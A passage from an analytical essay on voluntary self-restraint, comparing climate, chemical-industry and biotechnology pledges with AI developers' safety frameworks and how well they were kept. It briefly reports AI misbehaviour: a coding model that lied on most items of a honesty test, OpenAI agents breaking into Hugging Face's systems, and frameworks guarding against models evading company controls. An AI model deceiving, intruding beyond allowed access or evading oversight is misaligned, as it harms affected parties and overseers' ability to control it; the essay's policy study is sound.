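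A bigger difference is that the participants in these experiments aren't racing each other. When a leader gives tokens to the pool, a follower who keeps his own gets richer but doesn't take the leader's place. A developer that delays a model may lose its lead for good, and its rivals know this. These experiments are therefore a better guide to safeguards that barely slow a company down, such as publishing safety test results, than to pauses in training. For a pause, even the lower matching rate of a little under 0.5 may be too optimistic.

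## Voluntary pledges in climate policy, chemicals and biotechnology

Governments, chemical companies and biologists have all restrained themselves when no treaty or law forced them to, and they had far more at stake than students playing for tokens in an experiment. But they chose whether to pledge rather than being assigned at random, so those who pledged may have differed from the start from those who did not. This problem, called selection bias, complicates nearly every study of voluntary programmes.

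### Cutting emissions without a deal

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. The act binds British ministers but imposes no obligations on other countries, so from abroad it looked like a unilateral pledge.

The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Impact Assessment of the Climate Change Act* (2009) estimated the Act's cost at between £324 billion and £404 billion. If the rest of the world did nothing, the benefits would be £457 billion, with £32 billion from cleaner air and £425 billion from avoided climate damage. Britain would pay the whole cost but share the benefits of avoided damage with the rest of the world. To break even on the lowest cost estimate, it would have needed to receive more than two-thirds of the £425 billion itself. The department acknowledged that if global action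 could not be achieved, the economic case for continuing to act alone "would be weak".

The first aim the department listed was to show leadership and so raise the chances of a binding international agreement, in the hope that other countries would match Britain's commitment. But a government has an obvious reason to describe its motives this way, and the assessment also left out some private benefits, such as more secure energy supplies. Later events don't fit that hope alone very well either. Britain kept the act after the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 ended without a binding treaty, and in 2019 it raised the target from 80% to 100%.

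In 2007, European Union leaders promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the richer developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never moved up to the 30% target. Even the 20% pledge may have been a net loss, since Hahn and Ritz cite a cost-benefit analysis by the economist Richard Tol in which the costs of the EU's 2020 package exceeded its benefits in a range of scenarios. They suggest that altruism may explain some policies of this kind, but accept that domestic politics may explain others.

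Britain was also less alone than its critics thought. *Walking alone?* compared its climate policies with those of its competitors and placed it in a leading group that included France, Germany, Norway, Korea, Mexico and China. France, Japan, Sweden and Norway already had long-term targets of similar ambition when the department published its assessment, so the comparison does not show that other countries followed Britain.

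### Why countries' climate policies rise together

In Hoel's model, a country does less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, looked for this pattern in the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024, and found the opposite. If other countries pass twice as many laws in one year, a country is about 19 percentage points more likely to pass at least one the next year. In an average year, about a third of countries pass at least one. Melnick found a similar relationship in two indexes of policy strictness. When other countries' average score rose by one point, a country's own score tended to rise by more than 0.8 points the following year.

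These figures adjust for fixed differences between countries and for a steady trend in each. They can't rule out a common cause, such as cheaper solar panels or an approaching summit, which could make many governments act at once without copying one another. Melnick does not present the figures as causal. In any given year, the number of laws passed by "all other countries" is almost the same whichever country is left out, so the comparison is mostly between years when many laws were passed worldwide and years when few were.

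Melnick's own explanation is that governments learn from each other. They don't know whether a green economy will be profitable, so when a government sees others investing in one, it infers that they are optimistic. The temptation to free-ride remains, as in Hoel's model, but learning outweighs it if a country's confidence in the economic benefits is greater than its fear of a risky investment. Melnick finds stricter policies in countries where the public gives climate change a higher priority, but this is only weak evidence for his mechanism, since voters can care a great deal about the climate without expecting wind farms to make money.

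If learning does drive the pattern, the harder AI safeguards are less likely to spread, because rivals that see a developer delay a model and lose customers will learn not to do the same.

Other researchers, including Aklin and Mildenberger, think that climate policy depends mostly on conflict within countries, not on free-riding between them. The conflict is between those who would gain from the policy, such as wind turbine makers, and those who would lose, such as coal mine owners. On their view, a government acts when the winners are stronger, whatever other countries do. This could explain why Britain kept its target after Copenhagen. Melnick replies that divided interests at home are compatible with free-riding abroad, since a government can listen to its turbine makers and still do less because its neighbours are doing more. That seems right, but it means that a pledge is poor evidence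 of what a government expects from its neighbours. Outsiders may likewise learn more from an AI company's pledge about whether its researchers or its sales staff won an argument than about what the company expects from rivals.

Carattini, Levin and Tavoni (2017), in *Cooperation in the climate commons*, are more optimistic about cooperation. They build on Elinor Ostrom's finding that people who share a local fishery or forest often manage it well without a government or private owners, provided they trust one another and can see what others do. They argue that some people also cooperate on a global problem if they agree on what good conduct is and can see at least some of it. They point to about 200 climate initiatives by cities, companies and other groups, with more than 20,000 participants, and interpret national carbon taxes and trading schemes as costly signals of willingness to cooperate.

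A count of initiatives doesn't measure how many participants would have cut emissions anyway to save on fuel. The condition about visibility matters more for AI. Like Ostrom's fishermen, frontier developers are few and know each other well, but they can't see each other's work as easily as fishermen can see each other's catch.

### Chemical companies with one reputation

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, because few people distinguished one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

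*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required these practices but set no performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but chose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

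King and Lenox checked whether members kept their word by using the yearly reports of toxic releases that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

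Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or concentrated on chemicals, and therefore had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also more likely to belong if they polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox had expected both results. A large company such as DuPont gets so much of the benefit of a better industry reputation that joining can be worthwhile even if other members free-ride, while a heavy polluter gains protection from critics and the courts.

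Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace picked up after 1990, but because of non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned the attention of activists and regulators towards the companies outside it. If so, a pledge can lead companies that haven't signed it to act more responsibly, even if its signatories don't.

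### Selection bias

Suppose that careful companies cut their pollution by 8% a year and careless ones by 2%, whether or not they join a programme. If only the careful companies join, members' annual cuts will be 6 percentage points larger than non-members', and the programme will look successful. If only the careless ones join, hoping to be taken for careful companies, it will look harmful. In both cases, the difference comes entirely from which companies joined.

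King and Lenox's second method deals with this by comparing each company with itself over time. But then only companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the programme's effect, and there were few of those. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, therefore uses the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer test, as long as cleaner techniques don't spread between Dow's plants.

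In the final version of their study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year, so joining cancelled out nearly four years of reductions. One possible reason is that members felt safer from criticism and put less effort into pollution control.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants by one method, and about 0.7 by another. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members seem to have kept the part of the promise that served their own interests, which fits the motive of direct self-protection. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports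 research suggesting that Responsible Care also raised the share prices of chemical companies by calming public fears. It describes better results in the programme's later years, when members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

The effect of AI pledges is also hard to isolate. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before the company published a framework, so if its models turn out to be safer than a rival's, the framework may not be the reason. Researchers also can't repeat Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's comparison, because a frontier developer doesn't have dozens of separate plants.

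### Does outside certification help?

By 2002 the association was tightening the programme. A spokesman told the student newspaper at Duke University, where Lenox worked, that a new security code included outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member had to have outsiders certify its compliance.

Third-party certification was the remedy critics had asked for, but it seems to have done little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had reported a decline, so the answer may depend on the method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities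 over the same years and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents. These findings don't prove that certification had no effect, but a large effect should have been detectable in samples of this size.

The best evidence for certification comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Outside auditors have to check anyone who adopts it. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. In a companion article (2005), they suggest that audits deter deliberate violations, while the standard itself helps managers who break rules out of ignorance. Every certified facility gets both, so the comparison can't separate their effects.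 An auditor can also confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without confirming that it produces less waste. Similarly, if an AI company's safety framework requires little, an auditor who confirms that the company followed it has not confirmed that its systems are safer.

### Biologists who paused and companies that screen DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published an open letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They promised to put off two kinds of experiment and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. One kind could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might spread.

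The letter had no legal force, but no breach of the pause is known. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it in February 1975 with precautions graded by risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently developed a central technique of the field, both signed the 1974 call for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, so the researchers with the biggest head start gave up some of it. They had good reason to expect others to follow, because few laboratories could do the work, most of those depended on public grants, and a biologist who ignored the pause would have had trouble publishing the result. The pause was also narrow, so researchers could continue most other experiments. It didn't stop anyone from profiting from the technique either,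 and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause.

Another kind of self-interest may also have influenced the scientists, since writing their own rules gave them a better chance of avoiding stricter ones. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s but passed none. The scientists would have written the same letter whether they feared a real hazard or wanted to keep politicians out, so the letter isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

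Companies that make DNA to customers' specifications face an ongoing free-rider problem. Since 2009, a group of these companies, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has checked customers' identities and compared the sequences they order with those of dangerous pathogens. When the software flags an order, an expert has to review it, which costs money and delays orders from legitimate customers. A competitor that doesn't screen avoids the expense and can deliver sooner.

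A buyer with bad intentions needs to find only one company that doesn't screen orders. If nine out of ten companies screen, the tenth can undo much of the protection the others paid for. Anthropic makes a similar point about one AI developer pausing development alone. A company may still screen out of self-interest, because it doesn't want to be the one that supplied an attacker. Governments can strengthen that incentive by steering public money to companies that screen. In 2024 the White House drew up a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from such companies, so screening would have helped them win customers. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework.

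### How near these cases are to frontier AI

| Case | Actors | Pace | What outsiders can see | Reward for being ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI | About a dozen companies | Months | Published policies and some test results, but little daily practice | Very large, and perhaps lasting |
| Climate policy | About 200 countries | Decades | Laws, and estimates of national emissions | Moderate, in new industries |
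| Responsible Care | About 1,500 companies, up to 160 of them members | Years | Yearly toxic releases from each sizeable plant | Small, since the industry shares one reputation |
| Pause of 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Months | Published experiments and what colleagues hear | Scientific credit and some patents |
| DNA screening | Dozens of companies | Days for an order | Whether a company fills a test order | Sales won on price and speed |

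The 1974 pause is the closest match in numbers and pace, and the most encouraging of these cases. But a laboratory that stopped for seven months risked losing a discovery, while an AI developer could lose its customers and the money for its next model by pausing. Developers would come closer to what Berg's group did by giving up one or two especially dangerous kinds of training and continuing the rest.

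Climate policy suggests that actors can come to do more together even without an agreement. That took decades, during which governments that acted early could see the price of solar panels fall. An AI developer, by contrast, may have to decide within months whether to match a rival's safeguard, before anyone knows how well it works.

Responsible Care is the closest in form to the AI pledges, because companies wrote general promises and then assessed their own compliance. Researchers could measure how little it achieved only because the law already required factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox doubt that a study like theirs could be done in most other industries.

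King and Lenox also describe a programme that seems to have worked better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. There were few companies, they hardly competed, and a regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from outsiders who know what is going on inside. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could be informed outsiders, but they can't shut anything down.

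## What AI companies' written pledges promise and how far they were kept

Researchers could test whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, worked because they had yearly figures on toxic releases. AI has no equivalent figures, so researchers can only compare the wording of a pledge with what the company has published and what outsiders have noticed.

The table compares the main joint pledges and OpenAI's Charter with two company frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

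| Pledge | Promised act | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful rival that is about to build artificial general intelligence, and help it | Possibly the whole business, but nothing until such a rival appears | Whether OpenAI has stopped, but not whether it should have | OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies |
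| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight commitments on testing, security, sharing information and public reporting | Low for reports, higher for security and thorough testing | Published reports and rewards for finding flaws, but little about security | Regulation on the same issues replaces them |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, and hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Low for publishing, possibly very high for holding back | Whether a framework exists | The company sets the thresholds and may change its approach if it explains why |
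| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Add safeguards before releasing dangerous models, and halt development of the most dangerous until it has specified adequate ones | Delays to releases and sometimes to development | Summaries of tests; OpenAI decides when outsiders should test too | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker, on certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2026 | Test new frontier models before their first release and reduce severe risks to an acceptable level | Mostly delays to releases | Little; Google decides what is acceptable | Google may take rivals' weak safeguards into account |
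| White House Accord, 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | Salaries, fees and managers' time | Whether the auditor and the committee exist | None, but the Accord sets no safety standard |

### A promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

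The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why such a promise could be valuable. In the two-team example, the leader's level of safety was its lead of 0.2 divided by an enmity of 0.5, or 0.4. If a promise like OpenAI's halved the trailing team's enmity by giving it a share in the leader's success, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

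OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, works only if the rival believes it. OpenAI left itself a lot of room by making itself the judge of the rival's values and progress and leaving the details to case-by-case agreements. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the pledge, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among OpenAI's attempts to align its incentives with a good outcome. That is consistent with founders using a public promise to constrain their successors, although the promise could also attract recruits.

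In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, a new list that does not include this promise. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the Charter's status is unclear. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he does not mention the clause about stepping aside.

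### The joint pledges

The joint pledges contain no clause that lets a company do less because a rival does less, but they limit the companies' obligations in other ways. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". According to Wang and colleagues, when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under the July wording, a company that stayed behind the frontier could have kept releasing better models without having to test any of them.

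The commitments also expire once regulation covers the same issues. The signatories may have expected this to happen soon, because the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also announced plans for an executive order and legislation. Donald Trump later revoked the order and Congress is at an impasse over a law, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they have lasted for more than three years.

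Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the Accord of September 2026. Its signatories promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check the controls. The Accord sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, a weakness that environmental certification shares.

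Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is only weak evidence that they wanted more than to forestall regulation, because a law that merely copied the Accord would add little to what they had already promised. They also expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which fits a competitive motive. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the Accord was "a start", according to Duball.

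### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both let the company consider a rival's weaker safeguards, though OpenAI's is more restrictive. OpenAI tracks whether its models could help cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

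OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if a rival releases a model this dangerous without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

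Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 4. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above 4. If the rival has the same clause, it can't respond by cutting its own, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But if a third developer releases a similar model with safeguards of 1, both can go lower. The clause prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else.

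In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. They focused on this short version, which looks worse alone than in context because OpenAI lists its conditions immediately afterwards.

Unlike the threat to stop cooperating in the repeated game, the clause does little to deter careless rivals, because OpenAI would still be more careful than they are. It makes more sense as a way to limit the sales OpenAI would lose if it alone were careful.

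Google DeepMind describes the free-rider problem in its framework. It calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and writes that some safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if "other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". Its protection of model weights can also be adequate if it is enough to "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities.

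This reasoning can be sound, because withholding Google's model protects few people if an attacker can already get the same help from another company's model. But Google's clauses don't include OpenAI's requirements to announce the change and keep safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards.

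A company that pledged only to express its values would not need such clauses. A company might include them because it hopes others will match its pledge, or just because it doesn't want to lose customers, so the clauses don't show which motive matters more.

Companies can also change their frameworks for reasons unrelated to rivals, and some changes make the frameworks stricter. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because persuasion no longer met the criteria, and it now handles persuasion through other policies. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision added earlier warning levels and raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

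### Scoring the White House commitments

To find out whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments, Wang and colleagues split them into 30 smaller promises, called indicators, using excerpts from the original wording. The commitment to share information became four indicators: sharing with other companies, sharing with governments, joining a forum, and using a forum to share information about risks.

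Two of the researchers then judged whether each of 16 companies had shown in its own public documents that it had done each of these things by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no decisions, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could raise its score by publishing more.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

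The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but the September and overall averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.) The first group's two-month head start can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices fitted the commitments better.

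The other scores support this explanation. The six highest-scoring companies, which averaged 74.4%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, less than the average September signatory. One company is weak evidence, but what kind of company signed seems to have mattered more than when it signed. This is selection bias again, since the companies with the best scores might have scored just as well without the pledge.

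Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the top scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The 22.9% figure can't be right, because it would require 11 indicators met out of a possible 48 across all companies, and the five companies that scored above zero met at most two each, or 10 in total. The 17% figure corresponds to eight.

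### Why silence is not proof of a breach

A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that describes its security in detail might help thieves, and it may not be free to reveal what it shared confidentially with a government or another company.

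How much outsiders can infer from a company's silence depends on how many careful companies would have spoken up. Suppose that half of 100 companies protect their model weights well, that 40% of those say so publicly, and that no careless company does. Then 80 companies are silent, and 30 of those are careful. A silent company therefore has a 37.5% chance of being careful, down from 50%, which is far from proof that it is careless. If 90% of careful companies spoke up, the chance would fall to about 9%.

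A lack of public information counts more against a company when it pledged to publish that information. OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses, both of which the public reporting commitment covers. Even here, the company and the researchers might disagree about what counts as an adequate report.

A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. The commitment to label AI-made audio and images had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that had such models averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium linked to the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations,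 although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 MIT Technology Review article that reached broadly similar findings by asking the companies directly. Heikkilä, who wrote it, contacted the first seven signatories and got answers from all but Inflection. She found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report flaws.

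### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then, made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late.

METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. Publishing a document is among the easiest and most visible things a company can promise, so this is evidence that companies don't reliably keep such promises.

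METR also compared the twelve frameworks, looking only at which topics each one covers. The comparison shows where companies were reluctant to commit themselves, but it doesn't grade the frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| How the company will update the framework | 12 |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
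| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies described how they might change their frameworks, but a third gave no conditions for halting development. This fits the explanations in which companies prefer modest pledges, although some companies may not have expected to build a model dangerous enough to need such conditions.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, found that the frameworks' effectiveness was still uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited.

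### The disputes of February 2026

In two such disputes from February 2026, the accusation came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher wrote her account for the group, so it includes the companies' replies only as their accuser reported them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative, before such a model is used on a large scale inside the company. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. In response to the accusation that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", it argued that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability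 it had no robust way to measure.

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI, because it describes the danger of a model evading the company's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it lists the required safeguard without that condition. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI cite a lack of autonomy as one argument that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI would presumably need evidence for that argument, and without a robust test it had little. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. That may be too strong, but their interpretation fits the text better than OpenAI's.

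Google's case concerned an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. On 12 February the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations when an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

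That inference is plausible but unproven. The two scores also exaggerate the change, because Deep Think should be compared with its own earlier version, not the standard model. If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test the model and failed only to tell the public, but outsiders can't check whether it did. The framework that Google DeepMind published in April also leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A new version of a model needs a full assessment only if its abilities have grown materially and Google believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

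In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The numerical limit made the problem much easier to spot, but it didn't prevent the release.

In Gallagher's account, each of the three companies justified its decision by arguing that its rule didn't apply to the model in question, and none pointed to a rival's weaker safeguards. This is easier than using an exit clause like OpenAI's, which requires the company to admit publicly that it is lowering its safeguards. A strict exit clause can therefore make little difference, because the company can instead interpret its rule as not applying.

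California's law on safety frameworks, already in force by then, added little pressure. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher, at a time when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. She cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who defends letting companies decide what their frameworks contain because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason for flexible rules, but it doesn't explain why companies should also judge whether they have followed them.

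OpenAI also makes some of its promises outside the documents it writes to comply with the law. In May 2026, it published a separate framework explaining how it meets the laws of California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). There it described the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company that breaks a promise to do more than the law requires may not have broken the law.

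### A stricter test for OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is the company's most demanding promise. But OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it can end a halt by writing a standard that it already meets.

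OpenAI did make some sacrifices for safety around this time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, which the company says slow its releases.

The timing suggests that the framework wasn't the only reason for these measures. OpenAI introduced them after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months earlier. If that is right, OpenAI had a detailed safety policy throughout but made some of its most expensive changes only after an embarrassing accident, so it looks as though the company adopted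 the policy symbolically and later acted to protect itself.

### Were the cheap and visible promises kept best?

The symbolic and competitive accounts predict that companies will keep promises that require little sacrifice and that their audience can see. Some of the indicators Wang and colleagues used roughly test this prediction.

| Promised act | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
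| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses that models are not suited to | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Test for all the dangers listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
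| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises at the top of the table fit the prediction well. Publishing a report on what a model can do also advertises the model, and joining a forum takes little effort. Most of the promises near the bottom require a company to spend money, give up some control or reveal something to outsiders.

Some scores don't fit this pattern. Helping citizens understand AI is cheap and good for a company's image, yet no company got credit for it. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws improves the product and is easy to advertise, but companies averaged only 34.4% on that commitment, and half scored zero. Vague wording may explain some of the low scores, since it is hard to show that a company has done enough to help citizens understand AI.

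Wang and colleagues also counted only public evidence, so promises that outsiders can check were bound to score better than others, even if companies kept them all equally well. Protecting model weights is the clearest example, because companies have their own reasons to do it even if no one outside checks. The low score could mean that they neglect it or that they do it without publishing evidence.

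The effect of a promise's difficulty is easier to test than the effect of its visibility, because some promises of similar visibility differ in difficulty. The twelve frameworks METR compared are all public, and in them companies were more willing to describe safeguards for released models than to say when they would halt development. The February disputes also suggest that difficulty matters, because they concerned safeguards and tests that could have delayed a release. But those cases came to light because a watchdog was looking for breaches, so they can't show how often companies kept difficult promises without anyone noticing.

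The outside audits promised in the Accord could provide better evidence, because auditors can examine safeguards that the public never sees. For now, the signatories have promised only that the auditors will report to a committee of each company's board.

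## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had to stop. The pledge is unusually well documented because Anthropic published each version of the policy and explained why it made and later dropped the promise.

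### The promise and the reasons for it

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, intending to define them once it knew more about models at those levels.

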